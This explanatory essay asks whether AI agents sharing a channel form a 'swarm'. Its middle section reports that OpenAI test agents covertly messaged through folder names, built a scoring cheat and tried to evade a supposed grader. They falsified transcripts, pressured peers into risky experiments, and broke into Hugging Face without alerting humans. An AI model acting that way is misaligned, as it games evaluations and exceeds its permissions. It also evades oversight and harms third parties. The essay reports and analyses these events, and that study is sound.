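# Whether AI agents that coordinate through shared messaging channels form a "swarm"

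## Agents, shared channels and the word "swarm"

AI agents are programs that use a language model to choose their actions. Companies now run hundreds or thousands of them, sometimes with a shared channel where they can leave text for one another. When agents exchange information, does the group become an agent itself, or is it only many programs running?

The question drew wide attention after the summer of 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 test agents at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began exchanging messages that summer although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some observers called these agents a swarm, a collective or even a civilisation, while others saw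 ordinary programs exchanging data on badly secured machines. Part of that disagreement is about what happened, but a good part arises because people use words, especially "agent" and "swarm", in several senses.

### The agent loop

Every agent is built around a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Suppose a user asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's README file. The agent, an ordinary program on the user's machine, combines this request with standing instructions and a list of tools the model may request, such as a command line, into a prompt. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, here perhaps a command that prints the README. The agent runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This can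 continue for hundreds of tool calls, until the model returns a final answer for the user.

The model only turns text into more text. The surrounding program, which engineers call the harness or scaffolding, carries out any action on files or websites that the text specifies.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the same loop as three equations. With $h_t$ for the agent's history at step $t$, $\alpha_t$ for its action and $o_t$ for what comes back, they are, in slightly simplified notation:

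$$\alpha_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(\alpha_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = f(h_t, \alpha_t, o_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is the decision function, which the language model supplies. $E$ is the environment, and $f$ appends the latest action and its result to the history. In these equations, anything outside the agent can affect the next action only by entering the history. This applies to a note from another agent, a web page or an error message.

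### One model, many instances

A model is the fixed set of numbers that training produces, and an instance is one running copy of it. The model stores no record of earlier requests, so only the history carries over from one step to the next. According to Bolin, Codex makes every request stateless, so the agent resends the history each time and the server need not keep anything from the previous request. When the history is about to exceed the context window, the maximum amount of text that the model can handle in one call, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. A thousand agents can therefore use the same model at the same time and have no memories in common.

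Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that only three things distinguish one agent from another: its context, its scaffolding and the underlying model. Agents that are alike in these respects tend to make similar choices. In one of the paper's experiments, 30 agents came online together to build a game, and 18 created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, a writing workshop with no guidance on subject matter, agents in several separate runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Because the runs were separate, the agents were not copying one another. When many agents do the same thing at once, that alone is therefore poor evidence that they have communicated.

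### Isolated copies, orchestrators and peers

The simplest way to use many agents is to run them in parallel and keep them apart. Kim and colleagues call a system independent when its agents work alone and something collects their outputs at the end. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* gives the examples of Grok 4 Heavy and o3-pro, which start several instances on the same problem. The agents can also have different jobs. Anthropic searches for software vulnerabilities by assigning separate agents to different codebases, or to different files within one. OpenAI's tests in July 2026 were also supposed to work this way, with tens of thousands of agents and no contact between them.

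An orchestrator is an agent or program that assigns work to other agents, called subagents. Orchestrators are usually used to keep the prompt from growing too long. After enough steps, the cluttered history makes the model's answers worse, and the orchestrator can avoid this by giving part of the job to a subagent that starts with a clean prompt and returns only its result. The orchestrator can call a subagent like any other tool, and Willison (2025), in *Anthropic: How we built our multi-agent research system*, notes that Anthropic's coding agent does this for some research tasks. Subagents can also have subagents of their own. Osmani, in *The Code Agent Orchestra*, describes a parent agent that deals with two "feature leads", each of which starts two or three specialists whose work the parent never sees.

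The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on a Chinese open model, shows how far a developer can build this arrangement into the model itself. The developers trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good results. They kept the subagents frozen and treated their output as something the orchestrator observed. Besides the reward for solving the task, the orchestrator received two temporary bonuses. The first rewarded it for starting subagents, since otherwise it tended to do everything itself. The second rewarded it for subtasks that subagents finished, because with only the first bonus it could earn rewards by starting subagents needlessly. The developers reduced both bonuses to zero by the end of training.

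They also measured time in a way that favours a sensible division of work:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\right)$$

The length of each stage $t$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes plus the number the slowest subagent takes. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, and these run for 10, 12 and 40 steps, the stage has a length of 41, although the group takes 63 steps in all. Splitting the 40-step job into two parallel halves would reduce the length to 21, but adding more small jobs would not reduce it. In such a system the orchestrator clearly holds the plan, so explaining where a decision came from doesn't require a theory of collective action.

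That is less obvious when the agents are peers that share a channel, meaning any place that several agents can write to and read from. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that worked on one shared codebase without active human intervention. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel. In its vulnerability research, Anthropic gave 45 agents a virtual machine each, the same prompt, 15 software projects to examine and a forum on which to coordinate. The agents reviewed each other's findings, but a separate arbiter agent made the final decision on whether a finding was new and valid. Anthropic believes that current agents work well together when they can treat one another as tools with a defined input and output, but have difficulty with long-lived peers that have their own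 goals and no clear hierarchy.

Real systems mix these forms, and Kim and colleagues call systems "hybrid" if they combine an orchestrator with contact between the other agents. Agents that share a channel may still have a leader. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a fantasy game, every group had a forum, but in some groups Anthropic also used the prompt to name one agent chief executive and tell the rest to take assignments from it.

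### Messages and shared storage

Programs communicate in two basic ways. In message passing, a program sends a message to a specific recipient. Email works like this, and so does a subagent returning a result to its orchestrator. With shared storage, a program writes to a place that other programs can read, without knowing which programs will read it or whether they have started yet. What it writes stays there until something removes it, so an agent that starts the next day can read what an earlier agent left. Many systems offer both. The "agent teams" feature that Osmani describes in Anthropic's coding agent has direct messages between teammates, a shared task list and locks that stop two agents from changing the same file at once.

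Shared storage can become a messaging channel even if nobody built it as one, because file and folder names can carry messages. Suppose two agents have no messaging tool, but both can create folders on the same server and list their names. Agent A creates an empty folder named "need_phone_list". When Agent B lists the folders for its own task, that name enters B's history as tool output. If B then creates an empty folder named "phone_list_is_in_archive_4", A will find the answer the next time it lists the folders.

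Carlini's compiler project used the same principle on purpose. In the simplified version shown in lecture slides from UT Austin, an agent claimed a task by writing a small file, named after the task, into a shared folder called "current_tasks". The agents in the Hugging Face incident put messages into directory names on a server that supplied them with software packages, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). As Wijk and colleagues understand it, that server was not built to hide users' activity from one another, so an agent could notice other agents' downloads before any of them had written a message. A channel requires only that one program can change something and another can observe the change. Isolating agents therefore requires securing everything they share, as well as withholding messaging tools.

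### How "swarm" came to mean so many things

The word's recent use in AI products began with a modest free software framework named Swarm, which OpenAI released on 11 October 2024, according to noze's *OpenAI Swarm*. The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces experimental multi-agent framework "Swarm"* describes its two main ideas: a routine is a set of instructions with the tools to carry them out, and a handoff lets one agent transfer a conversation to another, "like a phone transfer". The project's documentation, reproduced by the software index ecosyste.ms, describes a loop much like Bolin's with one extra step, "Switch Agent if necessary". The prompt contains only the active agent's instructions at any time, while the chat history stays the same after a switch. In the opening example, a user asks for agent B, whose sole instruction is to answer in haiku. This "swarm" was a single conversation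 whose instructions changed along the way. OpenAI labelled Swarm experimental and educational, and later replaced it with a product called the Agents SDK.

By early 2026, "agent swarm" was a selling point. Kimi's product announcement describes a "self-directed agent swarm" that uses up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls, and cuts execution time by a factor of up to 4.5 compared with a single agent. "Self-directed" here means that the model decides how to divide the work without a predefined workflow, not that the subagents direct themselves. Anthropic uses "swarm" both for the 45 agents on their forum and for the game-building groups that had a chief executive. Scientists who study swarms generally use the word for many simple members that produce order without a leader. That definition would exclude Kimi's system, which has an orchestrator, and Anthropic's game-building groups.

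Agents then used the word themselves. In its account of the Hugging Face incident, published on 26 August 2026, OpenAI reports that the agents sometimes described themselves as a "swarm" or "collective", and it adopts both terms in its own prose. The agents' choice of noun reveals little, since "swarm" was by then a common product term and a language model takes its vocabulary from existing text. But the word appealed to journalists. Three days after OpenAI's account appeared, Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) described "the swarm" as a single thing that had formed, spread and broken into real systems, and in the same article referred to a "sprawling hierarchy". In September CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* compared swarms to the hordes of digital extras in *The Matrix*, and Wright (2026) used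 the term in the headline of a story about oversight, *Why 'AI swarms' have some experts calling for stricter regulation*.

Usage was divided in October. In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) rejected the word for OpenAI's agents and proposed that such agents may be forming tribes instead. In *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree*, Dupré (2026) applied it to the tools one criminal used against more than 100 companies. A person had chosen to commit those attacks, while no such person was behind OpenAI's agents. The word now covers both cases, as well as a chain of phone transfers and an orchestrator with its subagents. These arrangements have little in common. They differ in who assigns the work and in whether the agents can reach one another, and the 2024 framework did not have two agents active at once.

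The confusion has misled at least one expert, the computer scientist Cal Newport. In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, Newport tried to calm readers by explaining what OpenAI meant by swarms. Newport gave the explanation that fits commercial products, in which one loop hands part of its job to a second loop to keep its own prompt short, and wrote that the result is "probably better described as a prompt management strategy". On 1 September 2026 Newport added a correction, saying that the details from Wijk and colleagues implied many hundreds of independent loops, each with little or no orchestration of others. Newport said the most unexpected part of the incident was that unrelated loops had begun to leave messages for each other.

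## What OpenAI's agents did on their message board in 2026

The messages that Newport found unexpected began on 12 May 2026, when an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs needed a protein database file and had no way to download it. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agent reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it left a note on Artifactory, the server that supplied the agents with software packages. The note read: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

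Four days earlier, another agent had written to the same server more or less by accident. Its task depended on Google Drive links, but it had no internet access. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, failed, and left a stray file behind. OpenAI's table of events dates the first stray file even earlier, to 20 April. The agents did not need a security flaw to leave the notes that followed, because OpenAI had given them a shared login to the server that let them add files and see what others had added.

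On 13 May other agents began to find the notes. Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton of OpenAI described the following weeks in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Agents in separate experiments replied to one another and shared security flaws they had found, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach*. Some assigned tasks to others or left scripts so another agent could continue their work. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the server, partly with the help of what they had read on the message board.

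### What the internal model learned in training

Press accounts of the talk are vague about whether these were training or test runs. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* describes the May run as testing, and SC Media writes that OpenAI began evaluating a "highly persistent" model in June. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, noticed in the video that the speakers called them training runs, which began on 7 May and 11 June. OpenAI has since confirmed that it was training new models in those months. The difference matters because in training, unlike in testing, a good score earned after reading another agent's note makes the model more likely to look for notes in future.

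One of these models later drove the July incident. It is an internal model, about the size of the public GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI trained it for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other abilities. In some training tasks the agents had an official tool for messaging each other, and OpenAI believes the habit carried over to tasks without the tool. Typically an agent would leave a note in shared storage as a memory aid, and another would find it, infer that other agents were present and start using the storage to message them.

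OpenAI searched the records of one training run and found that unauthorised communication overall had stayed about as common, while serious cases, such as agents passing data to each other, had become much more common. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose, so this account of its development relies only on OpenAI's analysis.

### The outage and the second board

An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the first board in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led on-call staff to a group of agents using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network, but the staff advised that the run did not need to stop. These agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a target program through a specified weakness and bring back a secret string, the "flag", as proof. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the Artifactory server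 and took it down.

Over the next two days staff withdrew the shared login, closed the flaw that had given agents administrator rights, and switched to a newly built server, which also wiped the messages. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for this response did not know about the board or understand its significance. Axios reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the afternoon of 8 July agents were exchanging messages again, soon mainly through folder names. The repair had removed the old messages but had not changed the internal model, which OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use.

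The new ExploitGym runs involved tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets that let them work for days. Wijk and colleagues give the launch date as both 7 July and 8 July, and their earliest transcripts start late on 7 July. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of the internal model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of these agents had tasks they could not complete. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets are impossible to break through the specified weakness. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, though some of these may be solvable. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to take part when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

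The agents had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products. The company had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking so that it could measure the models' full capabilities, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement, on 21 July, that the models had "reduced cyber refusals". It later built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that using the instructions and surrounding software from its products could reduce that tendency more than a hundredfold. The experiments are preliminary and measure only break-ins, so they do not show whether agents with the normal safeguards would still have exchanged messages.

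### The outside investigation

Most of what is public about the agents' conduct in the following days comes from Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They started with about 80 transcripts selected by OpenAI staff and ended with about 1,300, including the reasoning text that the models wrote before acting, and 1.2 million entries from the board. To check that little was missing, they tried to trace 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them. They traced 93 to the exact action and another six to an agent, so their counts of agents and messages probably cover nearly all of the board's activity.

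OpenAI had the right to redact the report. The investigators state that, except where they say so, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. However, it limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning, so much of the published reasoning is paraphrased. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They stand by their findings but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders influenced some judgment calls in the drafting.

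The transcripts did not show when each action took place, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had seen a clock. In tests of this method, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. The order of events within a few minutes of each other is therefore uncertain, and a few events may be badly misplaced.

A bigger weakness is that AI agents did most of the reading. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that three people could only spot-check. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it summarised a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making the deception clear. Wijk and colleagues warn that such summaries may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents were. The message count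 is therefore much more reliable than any explanation of why an agent sent a message.

### A request for help

The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. On 8 July it found that it could create folders on the rebuilt server and that other agents were using the same server. Some hours later it concluded that its task was impossible, because nothing in the target program used the output of the faulty part. At about 23:00 UTC it created a folder named "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The "zz" put the folder at the top of the list, because the agents' usual tool sorted names in reverse alphabetical order.

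Some agents had started a different board about five hours earlier, but this one grew faster. After three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had taken part and had sent over 70,000 messages and files, though most of the agents in the test never joined. Wijk and colleagues sorted the entries mainly by their opening words:

| Kind of entry | Number, 7–13 July |
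|---|---:|
| Information, ideas and replies | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results and offers | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as assignments, plans and vetoes | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

Only about one message in twenty was openly about coordination. This count is crude because it sorts messages by their opening words, and a reply may also settle who does what. Still, most messages seem to have been agents sharing information or asking each other questions.

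### A shared mistake about the scorer

Within an hour of the first message, an agent called c03220 suggested that agents could calculate the flag for any task from public information. The agents had a universal cheat within four hours, according to the investigators' summary. They could have stopped then, because OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the flag was correct and would have given full marks to an agent that submitted the calculated flag.

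But some agents had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check of whether the agent obtained the flag through the specified weakness. They assumed that OpenAI used this check too. One warned, "PAPER SAYS FLAG CAPTURE NECESSARY NOT SUFFICIENT". The agents expected a model to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had seen its flag too early. They called such an agent "poisoned" and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at their flags.

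Over the following days, agents on the board spent most of their effort trying to get around a check that did not exist. OpenAI notes that this work brought them "no improvement on evaluation score". The agents had earlier used the board to spread a correct method in a few hours, and their mistaken belief in the check spread just as effectively. None of them could see the scorer, so having more agents read the same posts added no new evidence about it.

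### PHASEONE[big] and the division of work

On the morning of 9 July, about ten hours after the board began, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 arrived with a much larger budget. It called itself PHASEONE[big] ("[big]" replaces a part OpenAI redacted) and asked for PHASEONE10841's notes. PHASEONE10841 decided that the newcomer could take over the research and posted a compressed file of its findings.

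PHASEONE[big] was itself poisoned. Its goals were to find a general method for making a calculated flag look legitimate and a way to hide that it had already seen its own flag. It reasoned, "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything," and then sent particular agents hundreds of assignments, which covered plans to replace the target programs with easier ones, interfere with the scoring and alter the transcripts. At least 96 transcripts contain records that agents had falsified. As far as the investigators could tell, these falsifications were all small tests.

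PHASEONE[big] was an influential coordinator in the group, although OpenAI had not put it in charge of anything. Other agents took its assignments because they read them on the board, and they often passed parts of the work on. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, falling from roughly 20% on 9 July to 5% by 11 July. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work from PHASEONE[big], directly or through other agents. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about one in six to nearly one in two.

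### HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP

The agents shared tools and storage and easily got in each other's way, so they developed a few conventions. An "owner" was the agent responsible for a piece of work, or the only one allowed to change something. Agents wrote HOLD to ask others to wait, STOP to ask them to stop, and VETO to block a proposal. Nothing on the server enforced these words, so they worked only if agents read them and complied.

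In 2026, OpenAI's agents sometimes used their message board to ask for objections before acting. In one team, agent B owned a file that the others needed. The file disappeared and B did not respond. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only B could write the file. D looked up what a teammate had done in an earlier emergency, announced a countdown on the board, and restored the file when no one vetoed the plan. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over. In another case, an agent considered using an email account it had found to ask a researcher for access to a dataset. It asked the other agents on the board to approve or veto the idea, and dropped it after a second agent vetoed it as social engineering.

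The conventions also failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, received no answer and went ahead. Another found its work overwritten despite a HOLD. OpenAI reports that one agent kept blocking a queue that others needed and ignored their requests to pause.

New conventions seem to have spread mainly by imitation. On 9 July an agent created a folder as its personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody wrote to it. Hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, created its own mailbox because the main list had become too long. This one filled up slowly. About eight hours after that, a third agent looked into a mailbox, inferred that mailboxes were a new convention and copied it.

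On 13 July, some agents began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages after one agent accidentally posted under another's name. A signature shows that a message comes from the holder of a particular key. By the end of that day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages. At least one reader acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Experiments at an agent's own expense

Agents could answer some questions about the scorer only by putting their own tasks at risk. The scorer ran after an agent had submitted its work and shut down, so no agent could normally report on its own scoring. Agent 49903 proposed leaving behind a small program that would send information to the board when the scorer started. The program could spoil the agent's result if it malfunctioned, and the information would arrive too late to help that agent. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried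 it. Agent 49903 also set one up, but deleted it minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

PHASEONE[big] revived the idea and assigned agents to recruit volunteers. On 11 July a recruit called URI23816B, with technical help from at least half a dozen others, sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer. A lone agent could not have obtained this information, because it would have stopped running before the information arrived.

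Recruiters preferred agents that had little budget left or were already poisoned, and they could be insistent. One told a reluctant volunteer that its experiment would save "hundreds" and asked it to "please honor commit". Another made its approval conditional on the volunteer accepting "permadeath". An agent with a very large budget left hesitated, then gave in. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This reasoning depended on the mistake about the scorer, because a poisoned agent could still have passed.

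Some experiments ended runs. Agent 53927 agreed to try to force a restart of its own machine and promised to report back. Its transcript stops right after the attempt, and within minutes other agents were warning everyone not to repeat it. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents on the board reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They add that the agents never found a general way past the scorer, and that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

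### The attack of 10 to 13 July

The attack grew out of the same search for information. PHASEONE10841 had noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked the board whether anyone had a login. On the morning of 10 July, an agent called 38148c found working logins that users had exposed on the public internet, 14 by OpenAI's count, and posted them. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Another agent did the same and published the method. A third, MARB051, stopped its own project, alerted the board and set up a place there to organise the work.

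The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack on Hugging Face rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. The 90% figure refers to 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of them may have helped only briefly. In total, about 700 agents took part. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of messages and files concerned Hugging Face. Agents specialised in different "lanes", and new coordinators, including JAN183411 and LILY, assigned agents to these lanes. PHASEONE[big] also sent some assignments, but apparently lost interest when no agent found a connection to the target programs. Over about two days, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained administrator-level access and copied private data and source code.

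Wijk and colleagues had an AI analyst label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour to find out why they joined. An agent could receive several labels. The analyst found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. It found a direct assignment or division of labour in only 25, and a wish to help peers or the collective in 21. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because of what they had read on the board, without being told to. Commentators have since interpreted the rush both as collective action and as many similar programs reacting alike to the same text.

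OpenAI and the investigators describe the motive for the attack somewhat differently. In July OpenAI said the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution", and its technical report still presents the attack as an attempt to steal answers. Wijk and colleagues think information about the scorer mattered more. When their analyst had to choose one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%, though the investigators found the two hard to separate. Both explanations fit, since the agents already had their flags and wanted to appear to have found them legitimately.

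Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but nearly all of them continued. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators describe one agent that declined to take part. Between three and six agents overall considered alerting a human, but none did.

### How the activity ended

The decline began before anyone had identified the attackers. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including JAN183411, stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that the analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. The agents had started at different times and had not been discussing an approaching deadline, so Wijk and colleagues suspect that an unidentified outside process ended their runs. The remaining agents carried on until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. One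 of them posted a last update reporting that a stolen login no longer worked.

The text on the server remained after the agents that wrote it were gone. Later agents rediscovered the board and began signing their messages too. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the server's storage and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert that day, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs within hours. Early on 20 July, they disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

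OpenAI still did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which had disclosed a break-in four days earlier without knowing who was behind it. The connection emerged later on 20 July, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about logins it had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already found two of them in its own investigation and replaced them.

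## The view that the agents were ordinary software exchanging data

At the end of August 2026, a few days after OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the incident as the rise and fall of three secret AI "civilizations". The essay was widely read and drew many objections. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) collected several in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. In one of them, the hedge fund investor Jared Kubin wrote that "agents literally just wrote text files and directory names to a shared drive".

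As a description of the mechanism, this is correct. In July the agents needed only the permissions for installing software to create the folders whose names served as messages. The argument that starts from this fact has four steps:

1. Programs have coordinated for decades by writing to storage that other programs read.
2. OpenAI's agents did the same thing, on a server that OpenAI had given them for another purpose.
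3. Sharing data in this way does not create a new actor in addition to the programs that share it.
4. The word "swarm" therefore makes the incident more frightening without telling anyone more about it.

People who hold this view claim that the programs, the storage and the people who ran them are enough to explain what happened. They don't necessarily think the incident was harmless. Newport, for example, wants strict legal liability for companies whose agents cause damage.

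### Blackboards and tuple spaces

The best-known early example of such coordination is Hearsay-II, a system for understanding spoken requests that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1970s. A stretch of sound may fit several syllables, and a run of syllables may fit several words, so they divided the work among independent modules. One proposed syllables, another proposed words, and others checked whether the words could form a phrase. The modules all read from and wrote to a shared store, the blackboard, instead of calling one another directly. Each posted its guesses there with a rating of how likely they were.

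Suppose a user asks for "papers by Newell" and the middle word is unclear. The word module posts both "by" and "my" on the blackboard. The phrase module finds "papers" next to them, posts "papers by" as a likely phrase, and predicts that an author's name will follow. Another module then compares the remaining sound with its stored names. Together, the modules recognise a sentence that none could have recognised alone. A separate scheduler selects which module runs next.

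In the 1980s the computer scientist David Gelernter developed a more general version, the tuple space, as part of a programming system called Linda. A tuple is a short list of values, such as ("task", 17, "page_17.txt"). A program can add a tuple to the shared space, read one that matches a pattern, or take one out. An idle worker program requests any tuple beginning with "task". If there is one, the worker takes it out of the space, so no other worker can take the same task. When the worker finishes, it adds a tuple such as ("result", 17, 342). The program that posted the task doesn't need to identify the worker that did it.

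AI agents have come to use this arrangement in ordinary circumstances. *An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes a week in which ten engineers at the consultancy Thoughtworks used agents to build a system for airlines to manage disrupted flights. The agents kept their work plans in the same repository as the code. To catch errors early, the engineers told the agents to continually save their changes and fetch everyone else's, which also let each agent see the others' plans. When an agent marked a line of a plan as in progress, the others left that line alone. When it finished, an agent waiting for that component would find the code and notes on how it worked. The engineers had not planned this, but they began to use it once they noticed it.

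Edwards-Alexander recognised the repository as an accidental blackboard. OpenAI's package server fits the description about as well:

| | Hearsay-II | Tuple space | OpenAI's agents, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared store | Blackboard | Tuple space | List of folders on the package server |
| Entry | Rated guess about a stretch of speech | Short list of values | Folder name carrying a message or a piece of a file |
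| Worker | Specialised module | Any program that asks for a matching tuple | Agent with its own test task |
| Choice of work | Scheduler picks a module whose conditions fit | Worker's pattern matches a tuple | Model reads the list and picks something |
| Claim on a task | Scheduler starts the module | Worker removes the tuple | Agent posts that it is the owner, or writes HOLD |
| Author of the rules | Developers | Developers | Agents |

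Some of the resemblances are close. Agents often ended a question with the label they wanted on the answer. One that called itself V8REG asked for replies under "zzANSWER_V8REG". It could then look for new entries starting with those characters, much as a Linda program looks for tuples that match a pattern. A folder name holds little text, so the agents split files across many entries. Wijk and colleagues found that 5,161 files took up nearly 973,000 entries.

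The agents also used standard data-centre techniques. Their virtual machines sometimes reset without warning, so an agent called NEWSIG set up a program that posted a signal to the board at regular intervals. When the signal stopped, other agents could tell when the reset had happened. Engineers call this a heartbeat and use it to detect failed machines. Other agents backed up their notes to the board in case their machines reset. An engineer who saw only a list of these techniques would have no reason to suspect a new kind of entity.

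### Volunteer computing

Software that exchanges data is still ordinary software when it runs on a large number of machines. From 1999 to 2020, the SETI@home project at the University of California, Berkeley, used volunteers' home computers to search radio-telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations. A central server divided the recordings into pieces and sent each piece to more than one computer so that it could compare the results. More than five million people took part, and their machines all contributed to the same search. Some people called the network a supercomputer, but nobody considered it a collective mind.

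SETI@home is a good answer to anyone impressed by the figure of 1,200 agents. It is less helpful as a comparison for contact between agents, because the volunteers' machines never communicated with one another. The server in Berkeley assigned all the work, and each machine ran a program whose purpose could not change while it ran. Blackboard systems are a better comparison for contact between agents, because their modules respond to one another's entries.

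### One model run 1,200 times

In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio objects that "1,200 agents" suggests 1,200 different systems when it really means one model run 1,200 times. There were two models, as Salvaggio also notes, but nearly all the agents ran on one of them. The runs vary only within a narrow range because they all come from the same training. Running many agents may give a company more chances to catch a mistake, but the agents may also all make the same one.

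Salvaggio therefore prefers the term "stochastic flocks". It builds on "stochastic parrots", which critics have long called language models because they put words together by probability without understanding them. Unlike "swarm" and "hivemind", the new term is meant to avoid suggesting a mind. Salvaggio thinks the wording matters because anyone who assumes a mind will misunderstand what it means for agents to "coordinate". Salvaggio still considers the behaviour worth worrying about, but less frightening than the usual words suggest.

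The investigators' findings support much of this view. Agents on the board often understood cryptic messages at once, even when the messages seemed to lack necessary context. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. A message from one copy to another can leave out whatever both would assume anyway. The quick spread of the agents' conventions is also less surprising, since an agent with the same training would probably find the same conventions natural.

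Both outcomes Salvaggio describes occurred. One agent decided on little evidence that the machine resets came at regular intervals, and told a team to prepare for the next one. The prediction failed, and other agents quickly corrected the mistake. But the agents' mistake about the scorer went uncorrected for days. They probably corrected the first mistake sooner because many agents experienced resets and could compare their times, while none could see the scorer.

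This view is weakest where it infers that agents running the same model will all behave the same way. Copies of a program act differently when they receive different input, and these agents had different tasks, budgets and histories. Some of them also noticed that they were duplicating work. The coordinator PHASEONE[big] reasoned, "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts", and gave different agents different jobs. Without a channel, a thousand copies would have kept duplicating one another's work. Salvaggio's description explains why the agents were so alike but not how they came to divide the work.

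### Objections to "civilisation", "excitement" and "death"

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whom Marcus quotes at length, objected to Patel's vocabulary almost line by line. Patel had written that agents "became giddy with excitement", "desperately wanted" things and died trying to get them. Seth replied that agents have no emotions, do not experience time and cannot die, since they were never alive. He wrote that an agent follows its code as water "finds its way down a slope", a comparison that Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) also reported.

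Seth argued that the words matter because they draw attention away from OpenAI's poor security, lead people to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourage calls for AI rights based on the idea that agents might suffer or die. Marcus agreed. He thought Patel's essay was more misleading because it was well written and mixed sound information with wild ideas so thoroughly that readers could not separate them.

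Seth's criticism is persuasive on the question of feelings. A transcript that contains "OH MY GOD!" shows that the model produced those words, but the account of the incident does not depend on whether the model felt any excitement, so Patel's critics do not need to prove that it felt none.

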